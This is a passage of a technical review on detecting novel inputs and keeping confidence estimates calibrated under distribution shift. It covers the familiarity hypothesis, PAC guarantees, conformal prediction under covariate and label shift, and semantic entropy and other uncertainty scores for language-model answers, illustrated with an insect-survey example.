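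Dietterich and Guyer asked why a score as simple as the maximum logit works. Their familiarity hypothesis is that the score measures the absence of familiar features, and that new features in the image contribute little. Dietterich gives the example of an elephant shown to a network that was never trained on elephants. Every logit stays low because the elephant's head fails to activate the features the network learned for other animals, not because the trunk and tusks reveal that the animal is new.

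Counts of active features fit this account. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image of a known class activated about ten features to a level above 1, while an image of a novel class activated only about six. But the missing activity might have come from the background, so Dietterich and Guyer ran an experiment to locate it.

They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses, as novel classes. Using an outline of the object in each test photograph, they made a copy with everything inside the outline heavily blurred and the background unchanged, then compared the features of the two versions. If blurring the object reduced a feature's activity, the feature must have been responding to something on the object. The blur leaves the outline visible, so the test can miss features that respond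 only to an object's shape.

Next, for each novel object, they compared every feature's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution for known objects of the predicted class. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, features that respond to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that normally become less active when the object is present, and count against the class, accounted for another 1.1. Everything else that depended on the object accounted for less than 0.2. Across all 857 photographs of novel objects, the first group accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. Dietterich has since reported similar results for Vision Transformers.

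Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions of the hypothesis. First, if only class-specific familiar features matter, the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which applies one set of weights to all classes. The table above shows that it did. Second, hiding a known object should make it look novel. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from novel ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Third, training on extra classes should improve detection by providing more features that can be missing. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 others to the training raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score still used only the ten known logits. This last result is weaker evidence, since richer training could improve almost any detector, but the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.59 with the same extra training.

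The hypothesis implies that new features can go undetected when all the familiar ones are present. In Dietterich's example, a classifier trained to recognize elephants would still label an elephant with wings as an elephant, because it ignores the wings. For the same reason, a photograph that contains both a known and an unknown object will have a high maximum logit, so Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one. Detecting the wings would require features that can represent them. Dietterich proposes training on as much varied data as possible, so that a network can represent most of the known world before it learns the task.

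### A guarantee against missed novelties

A developer cannot choose the threshold from the AUROC alone. The developer can easily limit false alarms to 5% of known insects by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the anomaly scores on held-out known insects. Limiting the share of novel items that are accepted is harder because it requires the distribution of their scores, and, as Dietterich points out, there are no labelled examples of classes that nobody knows about.

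Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way around this. Their method needs a clean set of known examples, an unlabelled set that mixes known and novel items, such as the contents of real kicknets, and the share α of novel items in the mixture. Let F_0(u), F_a(u) and F_m(u) be the shares of known, novel and mixed items with an anomaly score of at most u. The mixture satisfies

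F_m(u) = (1 − α)F_0(u) + αF_a(u)

and rearranging this gives the distribution nobody could measure directly:

F_a(u) = [F_m(u) − (1 − α)F_0(u)] / α

Suppose α is 0.1, and 90% of the clean scores and 82% of the mixed scores are below some threshold. Then F_a at that threshold is (0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.1, so the threshold misses 10% of the novel items and raises a false alarm on 10% of the known ones. The algorithm picks the highest threshold with an estimated miss rate no greater than a target q.

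Dividing by α magnifies errors. If the true share of mixed scores below the threshold were 0.83 instead of 0.82, the miss rate would be 20% instead of 10%. The guarantee therefore needs a lot of data. With n examples in each set, the true miss rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > ½ ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

With q, ε and δ all set to 0.05, which guarantees that the system detects 90% of novel items, this is about 7,900 examples in each set if 50% of the mixture is novel, 315,000 if 10% is novel and 35 million if 1% is novel.

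The formula can require many more examples than the method needs in practice. In 100 simulated runs with 10,000 examples in each set, 10% novel items and a target of detecting 98% of them, the method detected 97.5% on average. To guarantee the rate that 95 of the runs achieved, the formula would require about 860,000 examples. The guarantee holds for any detector, but a poor one raises more false alarms. With a target of 95%, the false alarm rate ranged from 4% to 27% on six tabular data sets and was higher on images.

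The share α is usually unknown. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper bound on it is enough, as long as novel items do not tend to have lower anomaly scores than known ones. But the bound has to be tight, because in their experiments overstating α by up to 0.01 raised the detection rate by 0.01 to 0.05 and the false alarm rate by as much as 0.34.

A bound can come from experience with earlier samples or from having an expert check part of the mixture. It cannot come from the scores alone, because novel items that score exactly like known insects can't be told apart from them. Dietterich reports a method that estimates α from the scores under extra assumptions, but it guarantees a lower bound, and safety requires an upper bound. The theorem also assumes that future novel items come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. That is reasonable for a stream with a stable population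 of unlisted species, but not for an invasive species that arrives next year or an opponent trying to evade detection.

### When detection is learnable

Without the unlabelled mixture, the prospects are worse. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues asked whether a system can learn to detect foreign inputs from labelled examples of the known classes alone. They defined learning to mean that the system's expected loss approaches the best achievable as the data grow, whatever the foreign inputs are. They proved that this is impossible if known and foreign inputs may overlap in any way. The best decision for an ambiguous photograph depends on how often foreign objects look like that, and this frequency can vary even when the known insects stay the same.

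Ruling out overlap between known and foreign inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that when there is no overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, detection is learnable only if the system can represent every possible way of labelling the inputs, except the rule that labels everything foreign. One system that meets this condition memorises its training examples and treats any other input as foreign. It never accepts a foreign input, but it keeps rejecting some known inputs until it has trained on all of them, which would take practically forever for photographs.

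These results use a demanding standard, in which one amount of data must be enough for every problem in the family. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also consider non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of data depend on the problem. Several of the negative results then become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. They describe the earlier theory as highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. The drawback of the weaker standard is that a developer knows the data will eventually be sufficient, but has no single amount that is enough for all problems.

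### The wrong-question objection

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is the design of the detectors, which don't estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. A distance in feature space measures whether the network's features are unusual, and a softmax probability or a logit measures how clearly the network's output indicates one known label. Li and colleagues therefore expect some errors to remain however much the scores improve.

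Their experiments show failures in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the right label is uncertain even though the photographs are normal. Scores based on the logits could barely distinguish these from foreign images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the ImageNet classes, were classified as confidently as ordinary photographs, and every logit-based score was close to chance at detecting them.

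They also tested the usual remedies:

- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of foreign images. It improved the detection of most novel classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on known classes under covariate shift.
- Measures of epistemic uncertainty became less useful as the training data grew, because the network's parameters became more certain.
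- An extra class for "anything else" worked only for objects similar to its training examples. A network with cups and skyscrapers in this class recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.

A low probability p(x) under a model of the training data does not mean that an input is probably foreign, although modelling p(x) looks like a more principled approach. Li and colleagues show this with known data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the known data gives −2 and 2 the same p(x), although foreign values are far more likely to be near 2, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model with its mean far to the left fits the known data very badly, but it gives larger values a lower p(x) and so reaches an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible.

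The argument is weaker as an objection to competence models. If a photograph contains several objects and the classifier is likely to pick the wrong one, the system should reject it, even though the photograph is not foreign. A photograph from a new camera is foreign, but the system should still answer if the classifier can identify the insect. Li and colleagues recommend coping with mild covariate shift rather than just flagging it. The confidently misclassified textures are a failure whether the goal is to detect foreign inputs or to predict errors, and no threshold on the same score would catch them without rejecting many ordinary photographs.

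Li and colleagues consider an extra class the most natural remedy when developers can collect representative examples for it. In the stream survey, developers could collect examples of leaves and twigs, since much the same debris turns up in every net, but not of a stonefly that nobody expected to find there.

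## What the IID assumption supplies, and what happens without it

Suppose the survey team recalibrates its classifier and chooses its thresholds with photographs from Oregon streams in summer, then uses the system in Alabama in early spring. The larvae there are younger, and some genera are much more common. The system will still produce probabilities, prediction sets and anomaly scores, but their guarantees hold only for photographs from the same distribution as the held-out Oregon photographs.

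### Where each method uses the assumption

Recalibration uses the IID assumption twice. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, and the share of correct answers measured in Oregon applies to Alabama only if the photographs from both states come from the same distribution.

A certified threshold has the same limitation. The earlier upper limit of 16.8% on the true risk holds only for photographs like those used to produce the 500 held-out answers. If the accepted photographs are harder in Alabama, the error rate there could be 40% even though the Oregon calculation was correct.

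Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, and Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, isolate the step that uses it. Given the n + 1 scores in no particular order, each score v_i is equally likely to be the new one:

P(new score = v_i) = 1/(n + 1)

If true labels tend to get higher scores in Alabama, the new score is more likely to be one of the high ones, and the prediction set will leave out the true label too often.

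For an anomaly threshold at the 95th percentile of the held-out scores, the same argument keeps false alarms at about 5%.

### The odd position of anomaly detection

Photographs of known insects contain no information about the miss rate. Two streams could have identical populations of known insects, and therefore the same training data, held-out data and threshold, but very different miss rates. If the foreign objects in one stream are twigs, 1% of them might score below the threshold. If those in the other are an unlisted stonefly that resembles a listed one, 80% might score below it.

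Anomaly detection is meant to catch inputs that break the IID assumption, but developers can use IID data to set only its false-alarm rate. The method of Liu and colleagues can limit the miss rate, but it needs a sample that already contains such anomalies.

Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, ran into this problem when they tried to combine recalibration with anomaly detection. They divided the logits by a temperature that rose with an image's novelty score:

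T(x) = T_0 + T_1 × novelty(x)

Tuning T_0 and T_1 on ordinary held-out images usually gave a T_1 of zero, probably because the held-out set had too few novel images to show any benefit. To check this, unfamiliar images were added to the tuning data for a network that classified faces by gender. This gave a log loss of 0.297, compared with 0.328 for a single temperature tuned on the same images. The method helped only when the tuning data included examples of the novelty it was supposed to handle.

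### Covariate shift, label shift and a changed relation

How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, an early-season sample may contain more young larvae, while any given photograph has the same probability of showing each genus as before. A classifier that gave the true probability for every photograph would remain calibrated. But recalibration gives only an average probability over photographs with the same score, and that average depends on the mix of photographs.

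Among the larvae to which the classifier gave a confidence of 0.60, it was right about all the mature ones but only 20% of the very young ones. The two were equally common, so its accuracy was also 0.60. If very young larvae make up 80% of the photographs with this score, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, but the confidence stays at 0.60.

Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change but p(x | y) does not. Mayflies might become rarer after a pesticide spill, while each mayfly looks the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier that was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and suddenly starts to label 5% of patients positive. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common but probably doesn't change how it looks on an X-ray.

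Assuming covariate shift leads to a different correction than assuming label shift. If the only input were whether the patient has a cough, covariate shift would mean that a cough indicates pneumonia just as strongly in an epidemic as at any other time, which is wrong. Label shift is the more natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms or an insect determines what is in its photograph.

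The relation between input and label can also change while the inputs stay the same. If taxonomists move a species to another genus, the correct label for its photographs changes but the photographs don't. No test on unlabelled data can reveal this, so the team needs new labels. Lipton and colleagues point out that a classifier cannot be corrected from unlabelled data without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

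### When 0.80 should be 0.31

Suppose a classifier separates two classes, and the held-out set contains 1,000 examples of each. The classifier gives 160 of the positives and 40 of the negatives a 0.80 probability of being positive. This probability is calibrated, because 160 of those 200 examples are positive.

In the new stream, only 10% of the insects are positive, so 2,000 photographs include 200 positives and 1,800 negatives. Under label shift, the fraction of each class that gets this score doesn't change, so 16% of the positives (32) and 4% of the negatives (72) get it. The true share of positives at this score is now 32/104, or 0.31.

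Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give the general formula. Let w(y) be the new proportion of class y divided by the old one. Then

new P(y | x) = w(y) P(y | x) / Σ_k w(k) P(k | x)

The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the positive class and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the negative class, which gives a corrected positive probability of 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.2) = 0.31. The negative class is now more probable, at 0.69, but this is still below the threshold of 0.75, so the system should reject these photographs. Without the correction, it would label them positive and be wrong 69% of the time. A photograph would need an original positive probability of about 0.96 to have a true one of 0.75.

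The correction requires the new class proportions, which Lipton and colleagues estimate without new labels. Suppose the classifier labels 80% of held-out positives and 10% of held-out negatives as positive. These rates stay the same under label shift. If the classifier labels 17% of the new photographs as positive, the new share of positives q satisfies 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.17, so q is 0.1. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations based on the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to examples of each true class.

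The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated for this, but the equations must have a unique solution, and every class in the new stream must have appeared in training. A genus absent from training would distort the estimates for the others. Another approach finds the class proportions that best explain the predicted probabilities, which must be calibrated on the original data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that, after suitable recalibration, this approach outperformed the one based on the confusion matrix.

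Large corrections also magnify errors in the original probabilities. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a bound that multiplies the held-out error, summed over the classes, by twice the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In the example, this factor is 2 × 9 = 18. Errors in the estimated weights add another term to the bound.

### What experiments have found

Real shifts often combine several of these changes, so researchers have also measured their effect on calibration directly. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted a temperature on clean images and tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. Temperature scaling worked on clean and slightly corrupted images, but its calibration error grew with the corruption. Across the corrupted versions of ImageNet, the median ECE was 0.102 without correction,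 0.072 with temperature scaling and 0.032 for an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

Recalibration could also make calibration worse. In a test on advertisement clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some input features at random. Temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113.

Li and Hoiem used natural images instead of artificial corruptions. They trained their gender classifier on faces aged 18 to 59 and tested it on younger and older people as well. The error rate was 2.8% for familiar ages and 14.7% for the others, and ECE rose from 0.013 to 0.109. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by 73% for familiar ages but only 20% for unfamiliar ones. The shift had much less effect when the unfamiliar images came from a similar collection. For a classifier of everyday objects, ECE was 0.005 on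 the original collection and 0.010 on the other.

Averaging several networks helps because they tend to disagree on inputs unlike their training data, which lowers the average confidence. In Li and Hoiem's tests, an ensemble of ten recalibrated networks was the best method overall, but it took ten times as much computation and still had an ECE of 0.077 on the unfamiliar faces.

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, tested whether a competence model could be used to decide which inputs from a new domain to accept. For example, they trained a classifier on photographs, paintings and sketches and tested it on cartoons. They compared nine scores on 32 such tasks from six collections of images. They defined the competence region as the set of inputs with an anomaly score below a threshold, and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar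 images.

The table gives median results for two of the scores: the distance to nearby training examples in feature space and the maximum softmax probability. The gap, in percentage points, is the accuracy on accepted images from the new domain minus the accuracy on familiar images.

| Collection | Accepted, distance | Gap, distance | Accepted, softmax | Gap, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 66% | 0 | 84% | −4 |
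| OfficeHome | 82% | −13 | 84% | −12 |
| VLCS | 87% | −9 | 93% | −10 |
| Terra Incognita | 37% | −8 | 85% | −38 |
| DomainNet | 85% | −6 | 94% | −8 |
| SVIRO | 28% | 0 | 60% | 0 |

A threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images rejected between 6% and 72% of images from the new domains. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, the distance score rejected most of the images and raised accuracy by 32 percentage points. The softmax probability rejected only 15% of them and raised accuracy by 4 points.

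The scores still ranked inputs usefully, since accuracy generally fell as the anomaly score rose. But the developer could not know in advance how accurate the classifier would be at a given threshold. Müller and colleagues therefore used familiar images to estimate the probability of error at each score, and chose a threshold that should have preserved the original accuracy. This worked in most new domains with one score based on the network's features, though often at low coverage, but it often failed with the maximum logit. Classifiers trained to cope with new domains were no more accurate on the accepted images than an ordinary classifier.

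A larger study of calibration found that some simple measures help but usually have a drawback. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks, including the analysis of mammograms, chest X-rays and wildlife photographs. The shifts were realistic, such as a new scanner, hospital or location. For single networks, the best approach was to fit the recalibration map on the held-out images plus about a tenth as many unrelated photographs of textures. Temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a newer method designed for shift.

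On several tasks, this improvement came with worse calibration on ordinary test images, probably because the textures raise the fitted temperature. Li and Hoiem had found that a temperature fitted to familiar images was too low for unfamiliar ones, but a higher temperature can make a network underconfident on familiar images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the textures often worsened the calibration of ensembles even under shift. The best results came from fine-tuning large pretrained models, recalibrating each one without textures and averaging their probabilities. None of these methods guarantees good calibration in a new domain.

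### Reweighting the held-out data

Under covariate shift, developers can restore the conformal guarantee by giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new inputs. The weight w(x) is the density ratio, which is how common input x is in the new distribution divided by how common it was in the old one. Tibshirani and colleagues replace the equal probabilities 1/(n + 1) in the proof with

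w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

where the sum covers the held-out examples and x is the new input. The new input's own share is w(x) divided by the same total, and the method counts it as an infinitely high score. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the accumulated probability reaches 1 − α.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of test cases without shift, but only 82.2% when they resampled the test data to create a covariate shift. Under that shift, weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

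Weighting reduces the effective number of held-out examples, which is roughly (Σ w)² / Σ w². Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with two groups whose proportions change. Suppose, similarly, that 90 of 100 held-out photographs show mature larvae and 10 show very young ones, but the two are equally common in the new stream. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for each mature larva and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each young one, so the effective number of photographs is only about 36.

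To estimate the weights, developers can train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it gives input x a probability p of being new, w(x) is proportional to p/(1 − p). This requires many inputs from the new distribution, but not their labels. Even with only five measurements per example, one of the estimators Tibshirani and colleagues used sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

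Reweighting cannot work if a new camera makes every photograph recognisably different, because no held-out image resembles the new ones. It also fails for Li and Hoiem's faces, because the held-out set contained nobody under 18 or over 59. Reweighting therefore replaces the IID assumption with the assumptions that p(y | x) has not changed and that every kind of new input also occurred in the old data.

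Label shift is easier to correct because the correction needs only one weight per class. Podkopaev and Ramdas also show that conformal prediction with a separate cut-off for each label needs no weights. This works because held-out mayflies and new mayflies remain exchangeable under label shift, however rare mayflies become. However, the method produces larger prediction sets and needs enough held-out examples of every class.

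### Updating with new labels

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method is online, meaning that it adjusts after every prediction. It builds each prediction set with an error level α_t, then updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target, γ is a step size and err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which tends to make the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances nine hits. The level cannot drift far, because below 0 the system outputs every label and cannot miss, and above 1 it outputs none and must miss. Adding up the updates gives a limit for any sequence of data:

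|share of misses in T predictions − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

If α_1 is also 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. The share of misses can then differ from 10% by at most about 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and about 1.8 points after 10,000. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of how much stock prices would fluctuate. A version with a fixed error level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90% target.

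The guarantee requires a true label after every prediction. In the stream survey, a taxonomist would have to identify every specimen, which is the work the classifier was supposed to save. Labeling only the rejected specimens is not enough, because the update also depends on errors among the accepted ones. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a run of misses could still occur during one unusual week.

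Later methods are designed to adapt faster when the distribution shifts. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift to be known in advance, but converting them into coverage bounds requires a smoothness assumption. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) still proves only long-run coverage.

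Strict control of the average also has a drawback if the data are IID. A method with exactly 90% coverage on every prediction would miss 1,000 times in 10,000 predictions on average, with a standard deviation of 30. To keep the count much closer to 1,000, a method must make later sets too large after more misses than expected, and too small after fewer.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows how strict a guarantee of long-run coverage on any data can be before it makes coverage errors grow faster on IID data. The guarantee requires the share of misses after T predictions to be within κT^(−β) of the target, where κ is a constant and a larger β is stricter. For β up to 1/2, a method can meet this requirement and still keep its coverage errors on IID data at the same order as those of split conformal prediction, which add up to order √T over T predictions.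 For β above 1/2, the total must grow at least as fast as T^β. The method that achieves these rates uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the running total of misses would otherwise break the limit. The fixed-step method of Gibbs and Candès corresponds to β = 1, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even on IID data.

### Recalibrating on several domains

The team could instead collect held-out photographs from many streams, seasons and cameras. Roschewitz and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Yu and colleagues that uses labelled data from several domains to learn a suitable temperature for each. They call its requirements highly impractical, because the held-out domains must reliably represent the shifts the system will encounter. A less demanding version alters the held-out images at random, but this helps only if the alterations resemble the real shift.

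When a system is recalibrated on several domains, the IID assumption applies to the domains instead of the photographs. Here each stream is a domain, and if streams are exchangeable, the rank argument applies to whole streams. If the team measures the system's error rate in nine streams, a tenth has a 10% chance of a higher error rate than all nine, ignoring ties. Thousands more photographs from the same nine streams would not lower that chance, and if all nine are in Oregon, the figure does not apply to streams in Alabama.

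## Confidence in a generated answer: tokens, wordings and meanings

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question is an ordinary classifier. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and lists Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth as options A to D. The model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.56, the other three letters 0.16, 0.05 and 0.03, and all remaining tokens 0.20 in total. Dividing by the sum for the four letters, 0.80, gives Canberra a probability of 0.70. Developers can recalibrate this number on held-out questions, compare it with a threshold or build a conformal set of letters, as they would for a classifier of 54 insects. The IID assumption applies to the questions.

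In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) measured calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had seen calibration worsen similarly after reinforcement learning, and a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it.

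Those models are several generations old, but later work supports the first half of the pattern. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that models with only pretraining are usually calibrated for the next token. That calibration is enough for a competence model when the whole answer is a single token.

### The probability of a string

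A model that answers in free text has no list of options, so it can word the same answer in several ways, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If these strings have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and "Sydney" has 0.3, then no correct string is more probable than the wrong one, although the three correct strings have a total probability of 0.7.

The simplest confidence score is the sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities. It falls as an answer gets longer, as well as when its tokens are less probable. The earlier twenty-token answer, with a probability of 0.95 for every token, scores 0.36, but a three-token answer making the same claim with the same probability per token would score 0.86.

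Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the T tokens of the answer:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t ln P(z_t | x, z_1, …, z_{t−1}) )

Both answers now have a perplexity of 1.05, where 1 means complete certainty. But averaging reduces the influence of the word that matters. If the name of the city has a probability of 0.5 and the other nine tokens in the sentence have 0.99 each, the perplexity is only 1.08. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that dividing by length has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

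A variant called TokenSAR weights each token by its relevance, which is how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is deleted. "Canberra" therefore gets a large weight and "the" a small one. Like sequence probability and perplexity, TokenSAR does not add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. Its grouping step relies on entailment: one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Farquhar and colleagues compute the score as follows:

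1. Sample several answers to the question. The main experiments use ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Take the answers in order, and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other in the context of the question, add the answer to that group. If it fits no group, start a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the strings in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the token probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the samples instead.
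4. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

A second language model judges the entailment. The question matters as context because "Canberra" alone entails nothing, but as a reply it means the same as the full sentence.

Suppose seven of ten sampled answers mean Canberra, in three wordings that occur 3, 2 and 2 times, and the other three are all "Sydney". Counting each distinct string separately gives shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and an entropy of 1.37 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If answers with the same meaning are grouped, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61 nats.

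String entropy can rank two questions in the wrong order of uncertainty. If all ten samples for one question mean Canberra, in three wordings that occur 4, 3 and 3 times, the string entropy is 1.09. If five samples for another question are "Canberra" and five are "Sydney", it is only 0.69. Semantic entropy ranks the two questions correctly, at 0 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

The method is meant to detect confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw might give a different one. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, from trivia to life sciences, and asked for one-sentence answers. Semantic entropy had an average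 AUROC of 0.790 for separating right from wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for string entropy. A classifier trained on the model's internal features reached 0.687, and it did worse when trained on questions from a different data set.

Semantic entropy ranks questions without using labelled answers, so it cannot overfit to one type of question in this way. But a developer still needs labelled questions, similar to those the model will receive in use, to choose a threshold.

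The grouping can also go wrong. In one example, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It gave the year in one sample and the exact date in two others. The method put the year and the date in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Whether a year and an exact date count as the same answer depends on why someone is asking.

### Which score works at which length

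In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) compared nearly thirty uncertainty scores on tasks including question answering, school mathematics, translation and summarisation. They measured each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which compares the gain in average quality from rejecting the most uncertain answers first with the gain from rejecting the worst answers first. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

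The table shows results for two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, grouped by the length of the answer in characters. The degree matrix score in the last row is the average entailment between pairs of samples. Entailment can take intermediate values, so the method doesn't need to divide the samples into separate groups. In the Canberra example the score would be 0.58, because 58 of the 100 ordered pairs agree, including each sample paired with itself.

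| Score | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| TokenSAR | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Degree matrix | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

For answers of one or two characters, sampling had no advantage over reading off the token probabilities. On MMLU, sequence probability ranked first among the scores for Stable LM and second for Mistral. It also takes much less computation than sampling, since it needs only one answer. Vashurin and colleagues point out that many studies leave sequence probability out of their comparisons, which can make newer methods look better than they are.

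For longer answers, comparing samples worked much better. On summaries, most scores based on token probabilities ranked the outputs no better than chance, and weighting the tokens by relevance made almost no difference. Both models are small by current standards, so the pattern is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

Recalibration can turn an entropy into a probability. Vashurin and colleagues fit a version of isotonic regression to held-out pairs of uncertainty score and answer quality. The fitted function estimates an answer's expected quality from its uncertainty score.

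### How much the system must reject

Dietterich objects that such evaluations do not show how effective the scores would be in practice. He would prefer to know what share of questions a system must reject to reach 90%, 95%, 99% or 100% accuracy on the rest.

AUROC does not determine how many questions a system must reject to reach a given accuracy. For example, a model might answer 70% of questions correctly and have a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.79. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the system must reject about 85% of the questions to reach 95% accuracy, and more than 99% to reach 99% accuracy. If instead 58% of the right answers score above all other answers, and the remaining right answers are tied with the wrong ones, the AUROC is still 0.79, but the system reaches 95% accuracy by rejecting 55% of the questions and 100% accuracy by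 rejecting 59%.

Farquhar and colleagues also report the accuracy after rejection, averaged over all rejection rates. As a summary, this average has the same weakness, because a hospital that needs 99% accuracy gains nothing from good results at 80%. The coverage at a chosen error rate would be more useful, and the certified thresholds described earlier would give it for one kind of question at a time.

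### Consistent errors and multiple right answers

If all ten samples are "Sydney", the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point formally. The share of samples with the most common meaning measures agreement, and it can be 1 when every sample is wrong.

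Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they come from the same distribution. Recalibration doesn't help either, because it would give "Sydney" the average accuracy of unanimous answers, just as it gave the scrap of leaf the average accuracy for real larvae.

Dietterich cites research on one source of systematic errors. Language models do worse when the true answer is an unusual string, and they tend to substitute a more probable one. The wrong answer can get a high sequence probability because it is more typical of the training text.

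Semantic entropy outperformed the trained classifier, even though the classifier can also detect consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that confabulations were a main kind of error in the models they tested. The evidence is indirect, and the balance between confabulations and consistent errors may be different for models with other training.

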